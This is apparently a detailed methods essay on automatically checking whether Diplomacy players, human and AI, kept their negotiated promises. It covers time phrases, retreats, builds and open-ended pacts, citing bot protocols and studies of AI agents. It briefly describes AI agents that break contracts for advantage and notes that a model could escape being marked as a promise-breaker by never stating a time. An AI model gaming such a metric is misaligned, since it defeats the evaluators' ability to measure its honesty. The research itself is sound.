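"Until 1904" is harder because some people mean that the pact stops when 1904 begins, others mean that it covers 1904 as well, and the board doesn't settle which. Software has to make the same choice. The library of Su and colleagues includes the start of every interval and excludes the end, and its operator for the time between two dates has separate switches for including the first date and the last. Under either reading of "until 1904", an attack in F1903M breaks the pact and one in S1905M comes too late to break it. Whether an attack in 1904 breaks it is undetermined unless the conversation settles the meaning. If Germany had added, "and in spring 1904 we can see who's ahead", the pact would end with W1903A. "Through 1904" and "until the end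 of 1904" include the year, so a checker should treat them separately from "until 1904" and give them only that reading.

"By winter" sets a deadline, so it usually goes with a promise to act. In the table, the period ends at the fall retreats, but the last chance to move or support is the fall movement phase, F1902M. If someone says "by winter" when winter has already started, the deadline moves to the following year.

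The table treats "for two turns" as two movement phases, because most players seem to use "turn" that way. The official rulebook's six-month turns give the same result for attacks. But if software calls each of the five phases a turn, two turns from S1902M would end at S1902R, and Germany could attack in the fall without breaking its word. A checker should use this narrow sense only when the players are bots that define "turn" that way.

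The table deliberately omits some possible readings. For example, in W1902A, a player who calls the coming spring (S1903M) "this spring" might use "next spring" to mean S1904M. That seems rare enough to ignore unless the player has already called S1903M "this spring" in the same conversation.

### When "next turn" means now

"Next turn" is the most troublesome phrase in the table because players use it constantly. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studies Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. To explain its analysis of messages, the paper quotes one in which England tells Germany that Germany can take St. Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden "next turn", and that England will support it there. A few paragraphs later, the paper repeats the message with "this turn" instead.

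The change may be just a copying error, but both versions make sense and lead to the same orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues interpret the message to mean that England's fleet in Norway supports a German fleet from the Skagerrak into Sweden. To be in Sweden when the next turn starts, Germany has to move there with the orders it is about to submit.

The verb often shows which phase a player means by "next turn". With verbs that describe a position, such as "be in", "have" or "hold", it means the board after the coming moves, so the orders belong to the current phase. With verbs for an order, such as "move", "support" or "attack", it more often means the orders for the following phase. This isn't a firm rule, because a player who has just seen the spring results may think of the fall orders as the next turn, even though the fall phase has already begun.

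The board can clarify other parts of the message. "There" has to mean Sweden, although grammatically it could also refer to St. Petersburg. The two provinces don't share a border, so a German fleet that reaches Sweden this turn couldn't enter St. Petersburg next turn, even with English support.

This kind of inference is routine. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators, who could see the sender, the season and the board, translate 8,878 messages or parts of messages into a formal notation for meaning. Almost half, 4,412, contained no intended game action. Of the rest, only 598 had complete information, while 3,306 left out details such as a unit's type, location or nationality. Those counts don't cover missing dates, but players who leave out such details can't be expected to spell out a phase.

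Suppose that before the spring 1902 moves, Germany promises France, "I'll support you into Belgium next turn." Germany then holds in spring and gives the support in fall. It kept the promise only if "next turn" meant F1902M rather than S1902M. France's later orders can help the checker choose between these readings without biasing the result, because the checker doesn't have to look at what Germany did. If France didn't try to enter Belgium in spring but did in fall, France understood the promise to be about the fall, and the checker can drop the S1902M reading.

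### How bots attach a turn to an agreement

DAIDE avoids these problems by having no word for "next". It arranges its vocabulary in levels, so that simple bots need to understand only the lower ones. Level 90, "Future discussions", adds a single token, FOR, which attaches a turn or a range of turns to an arrangement. France and Germany could write their pact through 1902 like this:

FOR ((FAL 1901) (WIN 1902)) (PCE (FRA GER))

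PCE stands for peace. The range includes both the first and the last turn, so this pact covers all the phases from F1901M to W1902A. A single turn takes the place of the range when the arrangement concerns one set of orders:

FOR (SPR 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (RUS FLT GOB) MTO SWE))

XDO introduces an order that a player proposes or promises to give. In this example, the English fleet in Norway is to support a Russian fleet moving from the Gulf of Bothnia into Sweden in spring 1902.

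Each kind of arrangement has its own default timing, which FOR overrides. By default, an XDO applies to the next turn in which that kind of order is legal, so a promise of support that a bot makes in winter applies to the spring moves. Peace has no end date unless FOR sets one.

The position of NOT matters as it does in the logic for promises of restraint. NOT inside FOR means the act must not happen in any turn of the range, while NOT outside FOR is a much weaker commitment that the arrangement must fail in at least one of the turns. A bot that wants to promise support at least once in 1902 can't put XDO in a range from SPR to WIN, because FOR applies the arrangement to every turn in the range. It can offer the spring support and the fall support as alternatives joined by the token ORR, which means "or" and allows both.

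A researcher might translate plain English messages into DAIDE to make them easier to compare with the orders, but must then choose one meaning wherever the English is ambiguous. For example, "until 1904" has to become either WIN 1903 or WIN 1904, and someone who reads only the translation can't tell that the sender might have meant the other. The promise record should therefore keep the original wording next to the translation.

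Season names can also cause errors, because AUT covers only the fall retreats. Suppose a translator turns Germany's promise "I'll support you into Belgium in autumn" into FOR (AUT 1902) plus the support order. Players can't order support in a retreat phase, and because FOR overrides the default timing, the promise doesn't move to a turn when they can. The checker would not mark the promise as broken, since no phase allowed the support, even if Germany did nothing during the fall moves. If Germany had instead promised not to attack "this autumn", the same mistake would put the pact in F1902R, and the checker would miss a German attack in F1902M.

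It is safest to translate "fall" and "autumn" to FAL for moves or support, and to use AUT only if the message mentions a retreat. "Summer" needs the same treatment because its token covers the spring retreats. A player who promises an attack "this summer" may mean the spring moves or the fall moves, so the checker should list both.

### "Tonight" and "tomorrow"

In online games between people, "tonight" and "tomorrow" nearly always refer to real time, so the number of phases they cover depends on the game. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study of deception among experienced players, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues mention that a game can last a month. If a month-long game covers ten game years, there is a movement phase every day and a half on average. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, they allowed 10 minutes of messages per turn and stopped after 14 movement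 turns. The messaging in such a game takes less than two and a half hours, so "tonight" would cover the whole game.

The checker therefore needs a list of each phase's opening and closing times. It converts the phrase to a time interval in the sender's time zone and finds the deadlines within it. Suppose the spring 1902 orders are due at 9 p.m. on Tuesday and the fall orders at 9 p.m. on Thursday, with no retreats in between. At noon on Tuesday, Germany writes, "I'll leave Burgundy tonight." Only the spring deadline falls within "tonight", so the promise belongs to S1902M.

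If Germany had written "tomorrow", no deadline would match, because none falls on Wednesday. Germany could mean that the army will be gone by Wednesday, which again requires a spring order, or that it will enter the order on Wednesday, for the fall moves. This is the same ambiguity as in "next turn", and the checker should keep both phases.

Some clock phrases have nothing to do with the board. "I'll send my orders tonight" is about when a player submits orders. As long as the orders arrive before the deadline, nobody else will notice whether the player sent them in the evening or at lunch.

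Software that answers questions about stored records has similar rules for interpreting times. *MemFuse* (2026) prompts a model to resolve words like "tonight" strictly from the time of the question. An evening that runs past midnight still belongs to the named day, which is the right treatment for a deadline at 1 a.m. If the model can't work out a date, it has to report low confidence rather than invent one. But the prompt takes a plain "Thursday" to mean the most recent Thursday, because it is designed for questions about the past, while a promise for Thursday should be read as the first Thursday after the message.

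The checker should use the deadline that was in force when the player wrote the message, even if the organizer later changes it. If Germany promises on Tuesday to leave Burgundy "tonight" and the organizer then extends the spring deadline to Wednesday, the promise still applies to the spring orders.

Converting a word like "tonight" into a phase requires clock times, which not every record contains. A DAIDE server can send a bot the number of seconds left before the next deadline, so a complete log of its traffic makes the conversion possible. The published data of Peskov and colleagues give each message a season, a year and a place in the sequence, but no time of day, so "tonight" can at best be read as the coming orders.

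In games between language models, such as those of Duffy and colleagues, the evening doesn't matter. A model that writes "tomorrow" has probably picked up the word from human players, and the word could mean either the coming orders or the ones after them.

### Three messages from real games

Peskov and colleagues collected 17,289 messages from twelve games. The players entered their moves on the site Backstabbr but wrote to each other through a bot on the chat service Discord. The bot asked senders to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before passing it on. It also copied the game state from Backstabbr. Some messages have a winter label.

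One message in the data has no time phrase, but the positions on the board show which phases it refers to. In spring 1901, England tells France that it plans to move to the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea, and that it will take Norway "with a fleet and then convoy into bel". England starts with fleets in London and Edinburgh, and neither can reach Norway in one move. The moves to the two seas therefore belong to S1901M, and Norway and Belgium can't come before F1901M.

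In the fall, France complains that England has moved into the English Channel. England had only two fleets and had named a different sea for each, so at least one of the planned spring moves didn't happen. If a stated plan counts as a promise, England broke it in the first phase. England had marked the message as a lie.

In the same game, Turkey tells Russia that "Serbia will take your proxy order this turn" and suggests using it to support a Russian move from Rumania to Budapest. Here "this turn" means F1902M, even though the message is labeled spring 1902. A few messages earlier, under the same label, Russia had proposed that Turkey move an army from Bulgaria to Serbia. Turkey could have an army in Serbia only after the spring moves, so it must have written the message after the spring results came out, either during the retreats or before the label changed.

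Turkey marked this message as a lie. In later messages labeled fall 1902, Russia confirmed the move to Budapest, and Turkey replied that Serbia would support it, this time marking the message as truthful. Turkey promised the same order for the same phase both times, so its two messages belong in one record. A checker that relied on the labels would create two records and search the spring orders for support from an army that hadn't reached Serbia yet. It can catch such errors by checking whether the unit is where the sender says it is. If it isn't, the checker should compare the message with the next phase's board.

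The third message comes from the winter of 1901. Turkey has kept an army at home, and Russia calls this a little insurance against "an Armenian stab this year", meaning a surprise Russian attack through Armenia. Russia adds that it wasn't planning one anyway. No attack is possible in W1901A, so if "this year" refers to the future, it has to mean S1902M to W1902A, and Russia has more or less assured Turkey that it won't attack through Armenia in 1902. But Russia may instead be referring to the fall moves it has already made, in which case it has promised nothing. The present tense of the sentence about insurance favors 1902, and the past tense of the denial favors 1901. If Russia attacked through Armenia in 1902, the verdict on whether it broke a promise would be undetermined.

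## Promises that bear on retreats and builds

Suppose France tells England before the spring 1902 moves, "No new fleets this year." The promise runs from S1902M to W1902A, but France can build only in the last of those five phases, and only if it has more centers than units. Otherwise, France has no chance to break the promise that year. So besides the first and last phases, the checker needs a list of the phases in which the promise could be broken.

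### Which phases test which promise

A phase tests a promise if the promiser can give an order in it that would keep or break the promise. Most phases are the wrong type for a given promise. The type depends on s, the remainder after dividing the slot number by 5: movement if s is 0 or 2, retreat if s is 1 or 3, and winter adjustments if s is 4.

| Promise | Movement | Retreats | Winter adjustments |
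|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Yes | Yes, if a unit could retreat onto the partner's ground | No |
| Demilitarized zone (DMZ) | Yes | Yes | Only if the zone includes one of the promiser's home centers |
| Support | Yes | No | No |
| No new fleets | No | No | Yes, if the power can build a fleet |
| Leaving a province by winter | Yes, through the order to leave | Positions after the fall retreats settle it | No |
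| Disbanding a unit | No | Yes, if an attack has dislodged it | Only if the power has too many units |

The checker then removes every phase in which the promiser had no such order to give, for example a retreat phase in which it had no dislodged unit. If no phases remain, the promise has lapsed. Otherwise, the usual verdict rules apply to the remaining phases.

What a time word means also depends on the kind of order promised. DAIDE by default attaches an order to the next turn that allows it, and this rule suits plain English too. If Germany writes "I'll build an army next turn" in F1902M, "next turn" means W1902A, although in a promise of support it would never mean winter.

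BANDANA, a Java framework for Diplomacy bots that negotiate, stores the phase explicitly. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes BANDANA's order commitments as tuples (y, φ, o) of year, phase and order. A program that reads such a record can detect an order that doesn't fit the phase and request a correction before anyone relies on the deal.

Players often make promises about retreats and builds before anyone knows whether a retreat or build will happen. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, another setting where language models play Diplomacy, the models write to each other before each spring and fall movement phase, so a promise about a retreat comes before the attack that would force it.

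### Albert's lists of breaches

The bot Albert has one list of actions that break a peace and another of actions that break a DMZ. According to *Coding Press*, a partner breaks a peace with Albert by moving, retreating or supporting another unit into a province that contains one of Albert's units or centers. The list also covers provinces that border only Albert's centers, such as Wales when Albert plays England. Late in the game, Albert allows units in these bordering provinces so that an ally can pass through to another front.

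The DMZ list has the same three orders plus builds. A partner breaks the agreement by moving or retreating into a listed province, building in one, or supporting another unit's move into one.

A unit can't retreat into an occupied province, so a retreat can break a peace only by entering an empty center or an outlying province. Suppose France and Germany are at peace, and in F1902M Italy drives a French army out of Burgundy. The army retreats to Munich, which Germany has left empty. Germany loses the center even though France never ordered an attack, because centers change hands after the fall retreats.

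Builds are missing from the peace list because a power can build only in its own home centers, so a build can't intrude on a partner's territory. England may regard a new French fleet in Brest as a threat, but the fleet doesn't break a peace with no terms about builds. A checker that uses Albert's list can therefore settle a peace through 1902 after F1902R, one phase before its time scope ends.

No build can break a DMZ in Burgundy or the English Channel, because neither contains a supply center. But if Germany had agreed to keep Munich empty, building an army there in W1902A would break the agreement.

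Albert's DMZ list omits two requirements in the DAIDE definition. The powers must remove any units they already have in the zone, and they must not convoy a unit there. For example, England would break the DAIDE agreement by convoying a Russian army into the zone. A checker should include convoys, since a convoy helps the intruder as much as support does.

DAIDE sets no deadline for removing units. A unit can't leave before the next movement phase, so the checker can give it that one phase and count it as a breach if the unit holds.

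Albert treats a breach of a peace or a DMZ as an act of war that cancels all other agreements, so it is important to decide what counts as a breach. One retreat into the wrong province could free Albert from everything it had promised in return.

### A retreat into a demilitarized zone

Suppose France and Germany have agreed to keep Burgundy empty through 1902. In the spring, Austria dislodges the German army in Munich with an attack from Bohemia, supported from Tyrolia. Other German units occupy the Ruhr, Kiel and Berlin, and a Russian army occupies Silesia, so the dislodged army can retreat only to Burgundy. Germany sends it there in S1902R.

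This is a breach on Albert's list and under the DAIDE definition. Germany chose the retreat, even though it lost Munich against its will. Renegade Game Studios' official rules always allow a player to disband a dislodged unit instead of retreating it, so Germany could have kept its word.

How much disbanding would have hurt Germany depends on the season. If Germany disbands the army in the spring, it has one fewer unit for the fall moves. It can replace the army in winter only if it retakes Munich or gains another center.

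Suppose that Austria attacks in the fall instead, that Germany has as many units as centers, and that only Munich changes hands. Germany then has one center fewer, so it must remove a unit in winter if the army retreats to Burgundy, but not if the army disbands. Germany ends the year with the same number of units either way, and by keeping the promise it gives up only the choice of which unit to lose. Germany therefore has a much weaker excuse for entering Burgundy in F1902R than in S1902R.

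France may excuse the retreat anyway, especially in a face-to-face game, where Germany couldn't ask for permission because the rules forbid talk before retreats. The checker should still return "broken" and store the number of other provinces that were open to the army. A DAIDE server lists the possible retreats next to each dislodged unit, so this number can be counted from a complete log. A researcher can then report betrayal rates with and without cases where the only alternative was to disband.

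Whether a promise covers retreats can depend on its wording. "Burgundy stays empty" plainly covers them, but "I won't move into Burgundy" may not, because a player could say that a retreat isn't a move. The second promise can reasonably be read as applying only to movement phases or to retreat phases as well, so whether Germany's retreat broke it is undetermined.

Two units that retreat to the same province both disband. If a French army had also tried to retreat to Burgundy, the zone would have been empty afterwards, but both players would have broken the agreement by ordering the retreats, just as an attack that bounces breaks a peace. A checker that only compares positions would miss both violations. The documentation of Paquette's engine, *diplomacy.engine.game*, lists "bounce" as a possible result of a retreat, so the stored results would show the bounce.

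### Promises about builds

France can break a promise to build no fleets in 1902 only if, after the fall retreats, it has more centers than units and either Brest or Marseilles is empty and still French. Paris is inland, so France can build only an army there.

| France in W1902A | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No more centers than units | Lapsed |
| One build, but only Paris is free | Lapsed |
| One build, Brest is free, France builds an army | Kept |
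| One build, Brest is free, France declines to build | Kept |
| One build, Brest is free, France builds a fleet | Broken |

Counting lapsed promises as kept would make France look more reliable than it is. Suppose France promises every year for four years not to build a fleet, is able to build one in only one of those years, and does so. Counting the other three promises as kept means France broke one promise in four, even though it broke its promise the only time it could.

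The same argument applies to promises not to attack. Suppose Turkey promises England in S1901M that it won't attack this year. No Turkish unit can reach an English unit or center before winter, so that promise has lapsed too. A checker that is strict about builds but counts this promise as kept would be inconsistent. Computing which attacks were possible takes more work than counting builds, but the stored positions contain enough information to do it.

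A waived build in the log doesn't prove that a player held back. DAIDE requires a power to waive all its unused builds, even those it couldn't use because its home centers were full, so the checker has to look at the board too. If Brest was free, a waived build is good evidence of restraint, because players who decline a build usually do so for diplomatic reasons, according to Renegade Game Studios.

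A promise to build something needs the opposite test. If Germany promises before the fall moves to build an army in Berlin but earns no build that fall, the promise lapses. Germany breaks the promise if it uses its only build in Kiel or leaves its own army in Berlin, blocking the build. If a Russian army occupies Berlin, the promise lapses unless Germany let it in on purpose, which is seldom clear from the orders. Paquette's engine marks an invalid build order "void", and the checker can note it as it notes an invalid support order.

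Builds can also be conditions. In an example in the DAIDE syntax, England's proposal depends on whether Russia builds a fleet on the north coast of St. Petersburg, next to Norway. England proposes to support a Russian fleet into Sweden in spring 1902 if Russia doesn't build the fleet, but insists on supporting a German fleet into Sweden instead if it does.

Suppose Russia has no build that winter. It can't build a fleet, so the condition is true and England's proposal stands, although Russia gave up nothing. If Russia had promised not to build the fleet, that promise would have lapsed. The checker must not treat a lapsed promise as a failed condition, because that would release England from an offer Russia may already have accepted.

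### "I'll be out of Trieste before winter"

Suppose an Italian army enters Trieste, Austria's supply center, in spring 1902. Before the fall moves, Italy tells Austria, "I'll be out of Trieste before winter." The promise is about where the army will be, so the checker has to look at positions after the fall retreats, when centers change hands.

Checking one phase earlier, after the fall moves, can give the wrong answer. The Italian army might leave Trieste for Tyrolia while Turkey drives an Italian fleet out of Albania, and the fleet might then retreat to Trieste. Trieste would have no Italian units after the fall moves, but Italy would hold it at the end of the year and would have broken its promise.

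When Paquette's engine processes a phase, it returns the data from before the processing, so the positions it returns for F1902M are from before the fall moves. The checker should instead read the positions at the start of W1902A, or at the start of S1903M if nobody had an adjustment to make.

A move that bounces needs its own rule. If Italy orders the army to Tyrolia and a German army from Munich tries to enter at the same time, both armies stay where they are. A player who promises support keeps the promise by giving the order, even if the support fails, but Italy promised a result. DAIDE has separate tokens for these, XDO for an order and OCC for having a unit in a certain place.

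Treating every bounce as a broken promise would be harsh, because players write their orders at the same time and Italy couldn't know that Germany would block the way. But if every attempt to leave counted as keeping the promise, Italy could hold Trieste without breaking its word by ordering its armies in Trieste and Venice to Tyrolia so that they bounce off each other.

A workable rule asks who caused the bounce:

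- If another power blocked the army, the promise lapses, and the checker notes the attempt.
- If Italy's own units blocked it, the promise is broken.
- If Italy ordered the army into a province where an Austrian unit was standing, the checker needs to know whether Italy had reason to expect that unit to leave. A message from Austria saying so would be enough for the promise to lapse. Otherwise it is broken, provided that Italy had an empty province to move to.

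If Italy had made the promise a year ahead and held in Trieste during the spring, a bounce in the fall wouldn't excuse it, because it had an earlier chance to keep the promise.

The position test can also count a broken promise as kept. If Italy orders its army in Trieste to hold and Austria dislodges it, the army is out before winter, but Italy did not choose to leave. The checker should also require an order to leave, and so mark this promise broken.

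### The fleet that Turkey agreed to disband

Duffy and colleagues reproduce an exchange containing a promise that no order could fulfil at the time. In F1905M, the model o3 plays Russia and Kimi-K2 plays Turkey, which has nearly lost the game. Russia asks Turkey to order "F SYR D (self-disband) this autumn", meaning that Turkey should disband its fleet in Syria. In return, Russia offers an honorable exit and says it won't pester Turkey in future games. Turkey accepts and repeats the order.

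The models were about to write movement orders, and the project's page on the website Every doesn't list disbanding among the four choices. If Turkey had submitted a disband order anyway, the harness would eventually have replaced it with a hold. A checker that looked only at the fall moves would see that the fleet hadn't disbanded and might mark the promise as broken.

The letter D can refer to either of two phases. According to *Syntax for Orders*, the e-mail Judge accepts D for disbanding a dislodged unit in a retreat phase and for removing a surplus unit in winter.

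The fall retreats (F1905R) fit the words "this autumn" best, and a DAIDE deal to disband would automatically apply to the next retreat turn. But Turkey can order the disband then only if an attack dislodges the fleet during the fall moves (F1905M). Russia presented dislodgement as the alternative to disbanding, even though Turkey couldn't disband the fleet in the fall unless it was dislodged first.

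In winter, a power with too many units must disband exactly the excess, according to the documentation of a Diplomacy program on Hackage, the package site for the Haskell programming language. A player therefore can't volunteer to remove an extra unit. Duffy and colleagues report that Russia took Turkey's last center by fall 1905. With no centers left, Turkey would have to remove every remaining unit that winter (W1905A), whether or not it had promised to.

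The official rulebook counts winter as the last part of the fall turn, so "this autumn" could arguably include W1905A. This doesn't affect the verdict, because a compulsory removal doesn't show whether a player kept a promise.

| What happens to the fleet in Syria | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It stays in place, and Turkey has to remove it in winter | Lapsed |
| An attack dislodges it, and it has nowhere to retreat | Lapsed |
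| An attack dislodges it, it could retreat, and Turkey disbands it | Kept |
| An attack dislodges it, and Turkey retreats it | Broken |

Turkey could also have ordered the fleet out of Syria during the fall moves. If the fleet escaped an attack that would have dislodged it, Turkey's own move prevented the disbandment, and the promise is broken. If no such attack came, Turkey never had a chance to disband the fleet, and the promise lapses. The checker should note the move in either case, because Turkey had not agreed to move the fleet away.

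If Turkey did submit "F SYR D" in F1905M, the model's raw output would show that it tried to comply, even though the engine might have recorded only a hold. The checker should store the attempt with the verdict. No checker can test Russia's half of the deal in any phase of this game, because that promise is about future games.

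## Open-ended pacts and vague horizons

Before the spring 1902 moves, France writes to Germany, "Let's have peace," and Germany agrees. In spring 1904, Germany attacks Burgundy. The messages contain no time phrase to look up in a table, so the checker can't determine from the wording whether the peace still binds Germany.

Three kinds of wording leave the end of a promise open like this:

- "Let's have peace" states no time. The checker has to supply a default horizon, an end point that it uses for every such promise.
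- "Peace for now" and "peace for the opening" state a vague time, which rules out some end points without settling on one.
- "Peace until Turkey is gone" names an event. It has a definite end, but the checker has to follow the game to find it.

### What players expect from a pact

Diplomacy players share no rule that a checker could copy. In the webDiplomacy forum thread *Non-aggression pact*, a player describes an alliance with A and a non-aggression pact with B. When B went to war with A, A asked the player to support an army that A expected B to attack. The player saw this support as defensive and allowed by the pact, but B felt betrayed.

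The replies disagree. One member would have been angry too, because the support helped an enemy. Another suggests telling B that B had broken the pact by attacking a unit the player was supporting. A third says that terms like "non-aggression pact" have no "consistent precise meaning" and that it is better to ask how B will react.

Nobody in the thread discusses how long the pact was supposed to last or how a player should end it. The original player mentions making it "to buy time" during a war in the east, so they probably expected it to be temporary, though B may have expected it to last longer.

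The online Diplomacy site Playdiplomacy has a strategy article on the first game year. It advises players to seek demilitarized zones and non-aggression pacts with their neighbors before the spring 1901 moves. For the fall, it lists "maintaining or breaking" these agreements among the likely topics of negotiation. A spring pact must therefore still be in force in the fall, or there would be nothing to break, but players also seem free to reconsider it whenever they talk.

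Players of some other strategy games are more careful about notice. IC-Wiki's *Non-Aggression Pact*, from a guide to the online game Imperial Conflict, recommends that a pact specify what counts as an attack and how much warning a player must give before cancelling. In Imperialism Remake's *Diplomacy*, a design document for a computer game, a pact guarantees at least four turns of peace, after which a player can cancel it with a four-turn delay. Illwiki, a site for players of the fantasy game Dominions, has standard pact rules that a player wrote because broken treaties cause so much bad feeling in games that last for months. These rules don't bind Diplomacy players, but they could have written a similar notice period into their pacts if they had wanted one.

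According to *Non-aggression pacts*, some scholars of real treaties wrongly count other agreements, especially friendship treaties, as non-aggression pacts, and this is why scholars disagree about whether such pacts make war less likely. A checker that treats every "I'm glad we're friends" as a promise not to attack would make the same mistake.

### Pacts that end with an event

Suppose Austria and Russia agree to peace "until Turkey is gone", and Russia takes Turkey's last supply center in F1904M. Turkey must remove its remaining units that winter, so the pact's last phase is W1904A. An Austrian attack on Russia in S1905M would not break the pact, because it would already have expired.

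If Austria instead attacks in F1904M, the same phase as the Russian move that eliminates Turkey, it breaks the pact, because Turkey still existed when Austria wrote its orders. An event should end a pact only for orders that players write after seeing it happen.

The players may also disagree about what "gone" means. Turkey could lose all its home centers but survive with a fleet in Tunis, and Austria might consider it gone because it could no longer build. The checker should store both end points, the loss of Turkey's last home center and its elimination, and return "undetermined" if Austria attacks between them.

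The event that is supposed to end a pact may never happen. If Russia makes peace with Turkey, its pact with Austria should stay in force until Austria and Russia agree to end it. Otherwise, Russia could free itself to attack Austria just by sparing Turkey.

"Let's ally against Turkey" combines a promise to fight Turkey with a promise of peace between the allies. Albert, the bot whose rules for breaches appeared earlier, treats an alliance as an extension of a peace agreement, according to *Coding Press*. Once Turkey is eliminated, the checker should close the promises to fight it and give the peace a default horizon, because the players never set an end date for the peace.

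Only an event that the players mention can end a pact in this way. The forum player wanted peace during the war in the east. Unless B knew that, the end of that war didn't shorten the peace that the player had led B to expect.

### What "for now" promises

"For now" has to cover at least the orders that the players are about to write. A player could easily write "I won't attack you for now, but I might next year", whereas "I won't attack you for now, but I'm attacking you this turn" contradicts itself. An attack in the coming movement phase therefore breaks the promise, while a later one normally doesn't.

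When Germany adds "for now" to "let's have peace", it warns France not to rely on the peace for long. A checker that treats the two messages alike loses that warning. Someone might read "for now" as "until I tell you otherwise", so that Germany would break its word by attacking without warning a year later, but Germany could have promised that by writing only "let's have peace".

The simplest end point for "now" is the next negotiation before a move, when France can ask whether the peace still holds. If Germany writes "no attacks for now" before the fall 1902 moves, the promise runs from F1902M to W1902A, including any fall retreats. The same message before the spring moves covers S1902M and S1902R. If the game allows messages in winter, a promise sent then has to cover the next spring moves, because nobody can attack before then.

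A promise to do something "for a while" should cover at least two movement phases, because someone who attacks after only one has hardly waited a while. After two, the phrase is too vague for the checker to reach a verdict.

"For the opening" could mean the spring 1901 moves, the whole of 1901, or the early part of the game. The checker can usually drop the spring-only reading. Playdiplomacy notes that Venice and Trieste are the only place where two powers' home centers create tension from the start, so for most other neighbors a promise not to attack in spring 1901 alone would rule out almost nothing. The pact should therefore run at least to W1901A. Whether an attack in 1902 would break it is undetermined unless other messages clarify what the players mean by "opening."

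### Possible default horizons

When players state no time, the checker has six main options. The table shows when each would end a peace that France and Germany make in 1902, with four movement phases as an example of a fixed number.

| Default horizon | Peace made before the spring moves | Peace made before the fall moves |
|---|---|---|
| Next movement phase | S1902M | F1902M |
| End of the game year | W1902A | W1902A |
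| Four movement phases | F1903M | S1904M |
| Until notice | When one side ends it | When one side ends it |
| Until the stated reason ends | When the reason ends | When the reason ends |
| No verdict | No end point | No end point |

Ending an open-ended promise at the next movement phase is the easiest rule to program. Duffy and colleagues do this in their promise tracker, where one language model finds promises and another checks them against the next set of orders. This avoids accusing a player of breaking a promise that everyone has forgotten. But under this rule, Germany could agree to peace with France in the spring and attack in the fall without breaking its word, even though France would expect the peace to last longer.

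The message syntax of the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) makes the same distinction. Most of its arrangements last for a single turn, but it describes peace, alliances and demilitarized zones as continuous.

Players naturally reconsider their alliances at the end of the game year, because they have just seen who gained centers and what everyone built. But if a pact expires then, its length depends on the season in which it was made. A peace agreed in the spring talks covers two movement phases, and one agreed in the fall talks covers only one. A player who proposes peace in the fall probably doesn't mean a shorter peace than one who proposes it in the spring.

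A fixed number of movement phases treats the two seasons equally, but the message gives no basis for choosing two, four or six. A researcher has to choose the number, like the list of readings for an ambiguous phrase, before looking at the later orders.

Treating an open-ended pact as lasting "until notice" is closest to what its words mean. France can rely on the peace until Germany ends it, and neither player has to renew it before every move. But the pact can last too long. Only one power can win outright, so many alliances end in an attack, and an attack in 1912 could count as breaking a promise made in a single line in 1901. The checker also has to recognize notice in plain English, including hints such as "I can't guarantee anything anymore".

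When a message gives a reason for a pact, as in "Let's have peace while we both deal with Russia," the pact can end when the reason no longer applies. That point can be hard to assign to a phase because a reason can fade gradually, whereas an event such as the capture of a center happens in a particular phase. Many pacts give no reason, so the checker still needs another default for those.

Returning no verdict avoids inventing a date the players never agreed on, but it rewards vagueness. If developers rank or train models by how rarely they break promises, a model can avoid ever being marked as breaking one by never mentioning a time.

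Formal promises need a duration too. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, players can attach machine-checkable pledges to their messages to keep peace, give support or stay out of a province, and the game records a broken pledge as a "STAB". A researcher should find out how long a pledge of peace lasts before comparing STAB counts with other betrayal rates.

For a promise not to attack, "until notice" seems the best starting point, provided that the checker limits how long the pact can last through silence. But if Germany promises an action without a date, such as "I'll support you into Belgium", "until notice" would never make the support due. DAIDE's rule works better for these promises because it applies them to the next movement phase.

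### How Albert handles conflicting deals

When a new deal conflicts with an old one and lasts at least as long, Albert treats it as a replacement, so the old deal does not return when the new one ends. Albert treats a shorter deal as an exception, after which the old deal applies again.

*Coding Press* illustrates replacement with a division of supply centers. England and France agree that England will get Holland and Denmark, and France will get Belgium and Munich. They then agree that France will get Holland instead, and later cancel that change. Under Albert's rule, they are left with no agreement about Holland, although England might expect to get it back.

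The next table applies both rules to an invented agreement about the English Channel.

| Talks before | What England and France agree | Effect on the old deal | May a French fleet enter the Channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1901M | Both stay out of the Channel | None yet | No |
| S1902M | The French fleet in Brest may enter this spring | Exception | Yes, in S1902M only |
| F1902M | Nothing new | The original deal applies in full | No |
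| S1903M | The Channel is no longer demilitarized | Replacement | Yes |
| F1903M | They cancel the spring 1903 deal | The original deal doesn't return | Yes, since no deal forbids it |

If the French fleet enters in spring 1902, it has to leave in the fall under the DAIDE definition of a demilitarized zone, because the exception allowed France to enter that spring but not to stay.

A checker can also use the rule for exceptions with human players, because a one-time favor rarely means the rest of the agreement is over. The replacement rule is riskier. If England writes in 1903, "Forget what we said about the Channel in spring," France could think the demilitarized zone is back. The checker should then store both readings.

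DAIDE's only rule here is that a later agreement takes precedence over a conflicting earlier one. Another bot could follow the syntax and still conclude that the spring 1902 favor had ended the demilitarized zone. Anyone who checks games between bots therefore needs to know each bot's rules as well as the shared language.

### Contracts that last for one step

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, gave their Diplomacy agents much shorter agreements, each covering only the upcoming time step. In one of their two protocols, each pair of agents can make a peace contract, which takes effect only if both propose it. An agent violates it by trying to move into a province where the partner has a unit, entering or holding one of the partner's centers, or helping another unit do so.

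This design makes notice unnecessary. An agent that wants to attack can choose not to propose peace for the coming turn, and then no contract forbids the attack. If it agrees to peace and attacks anyway, the contract was clearly still in force.

An agent can still gain by breaking such a contract. Kramár and colleagues first had agents that always kept their contracts play against "Conditional Deviators", which looked for the best move for themselves, assuming their partners would keep their word. The deviators won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

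The researchers then gave the honest agents two ways to respond. "Binary Negotiators" stop making deals with an agent that has broken a contract with them. "Sanctioning Agents" go further and choose moves partly to reduce the offender's chance of winning, which they weigh as heavily as their own. Both responses last for the rest of the game, although the broken contract covered only one step. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe refusing to communicate as a mild reaction. Sanctions worked better, and when most players were Sanctioning Agents, deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

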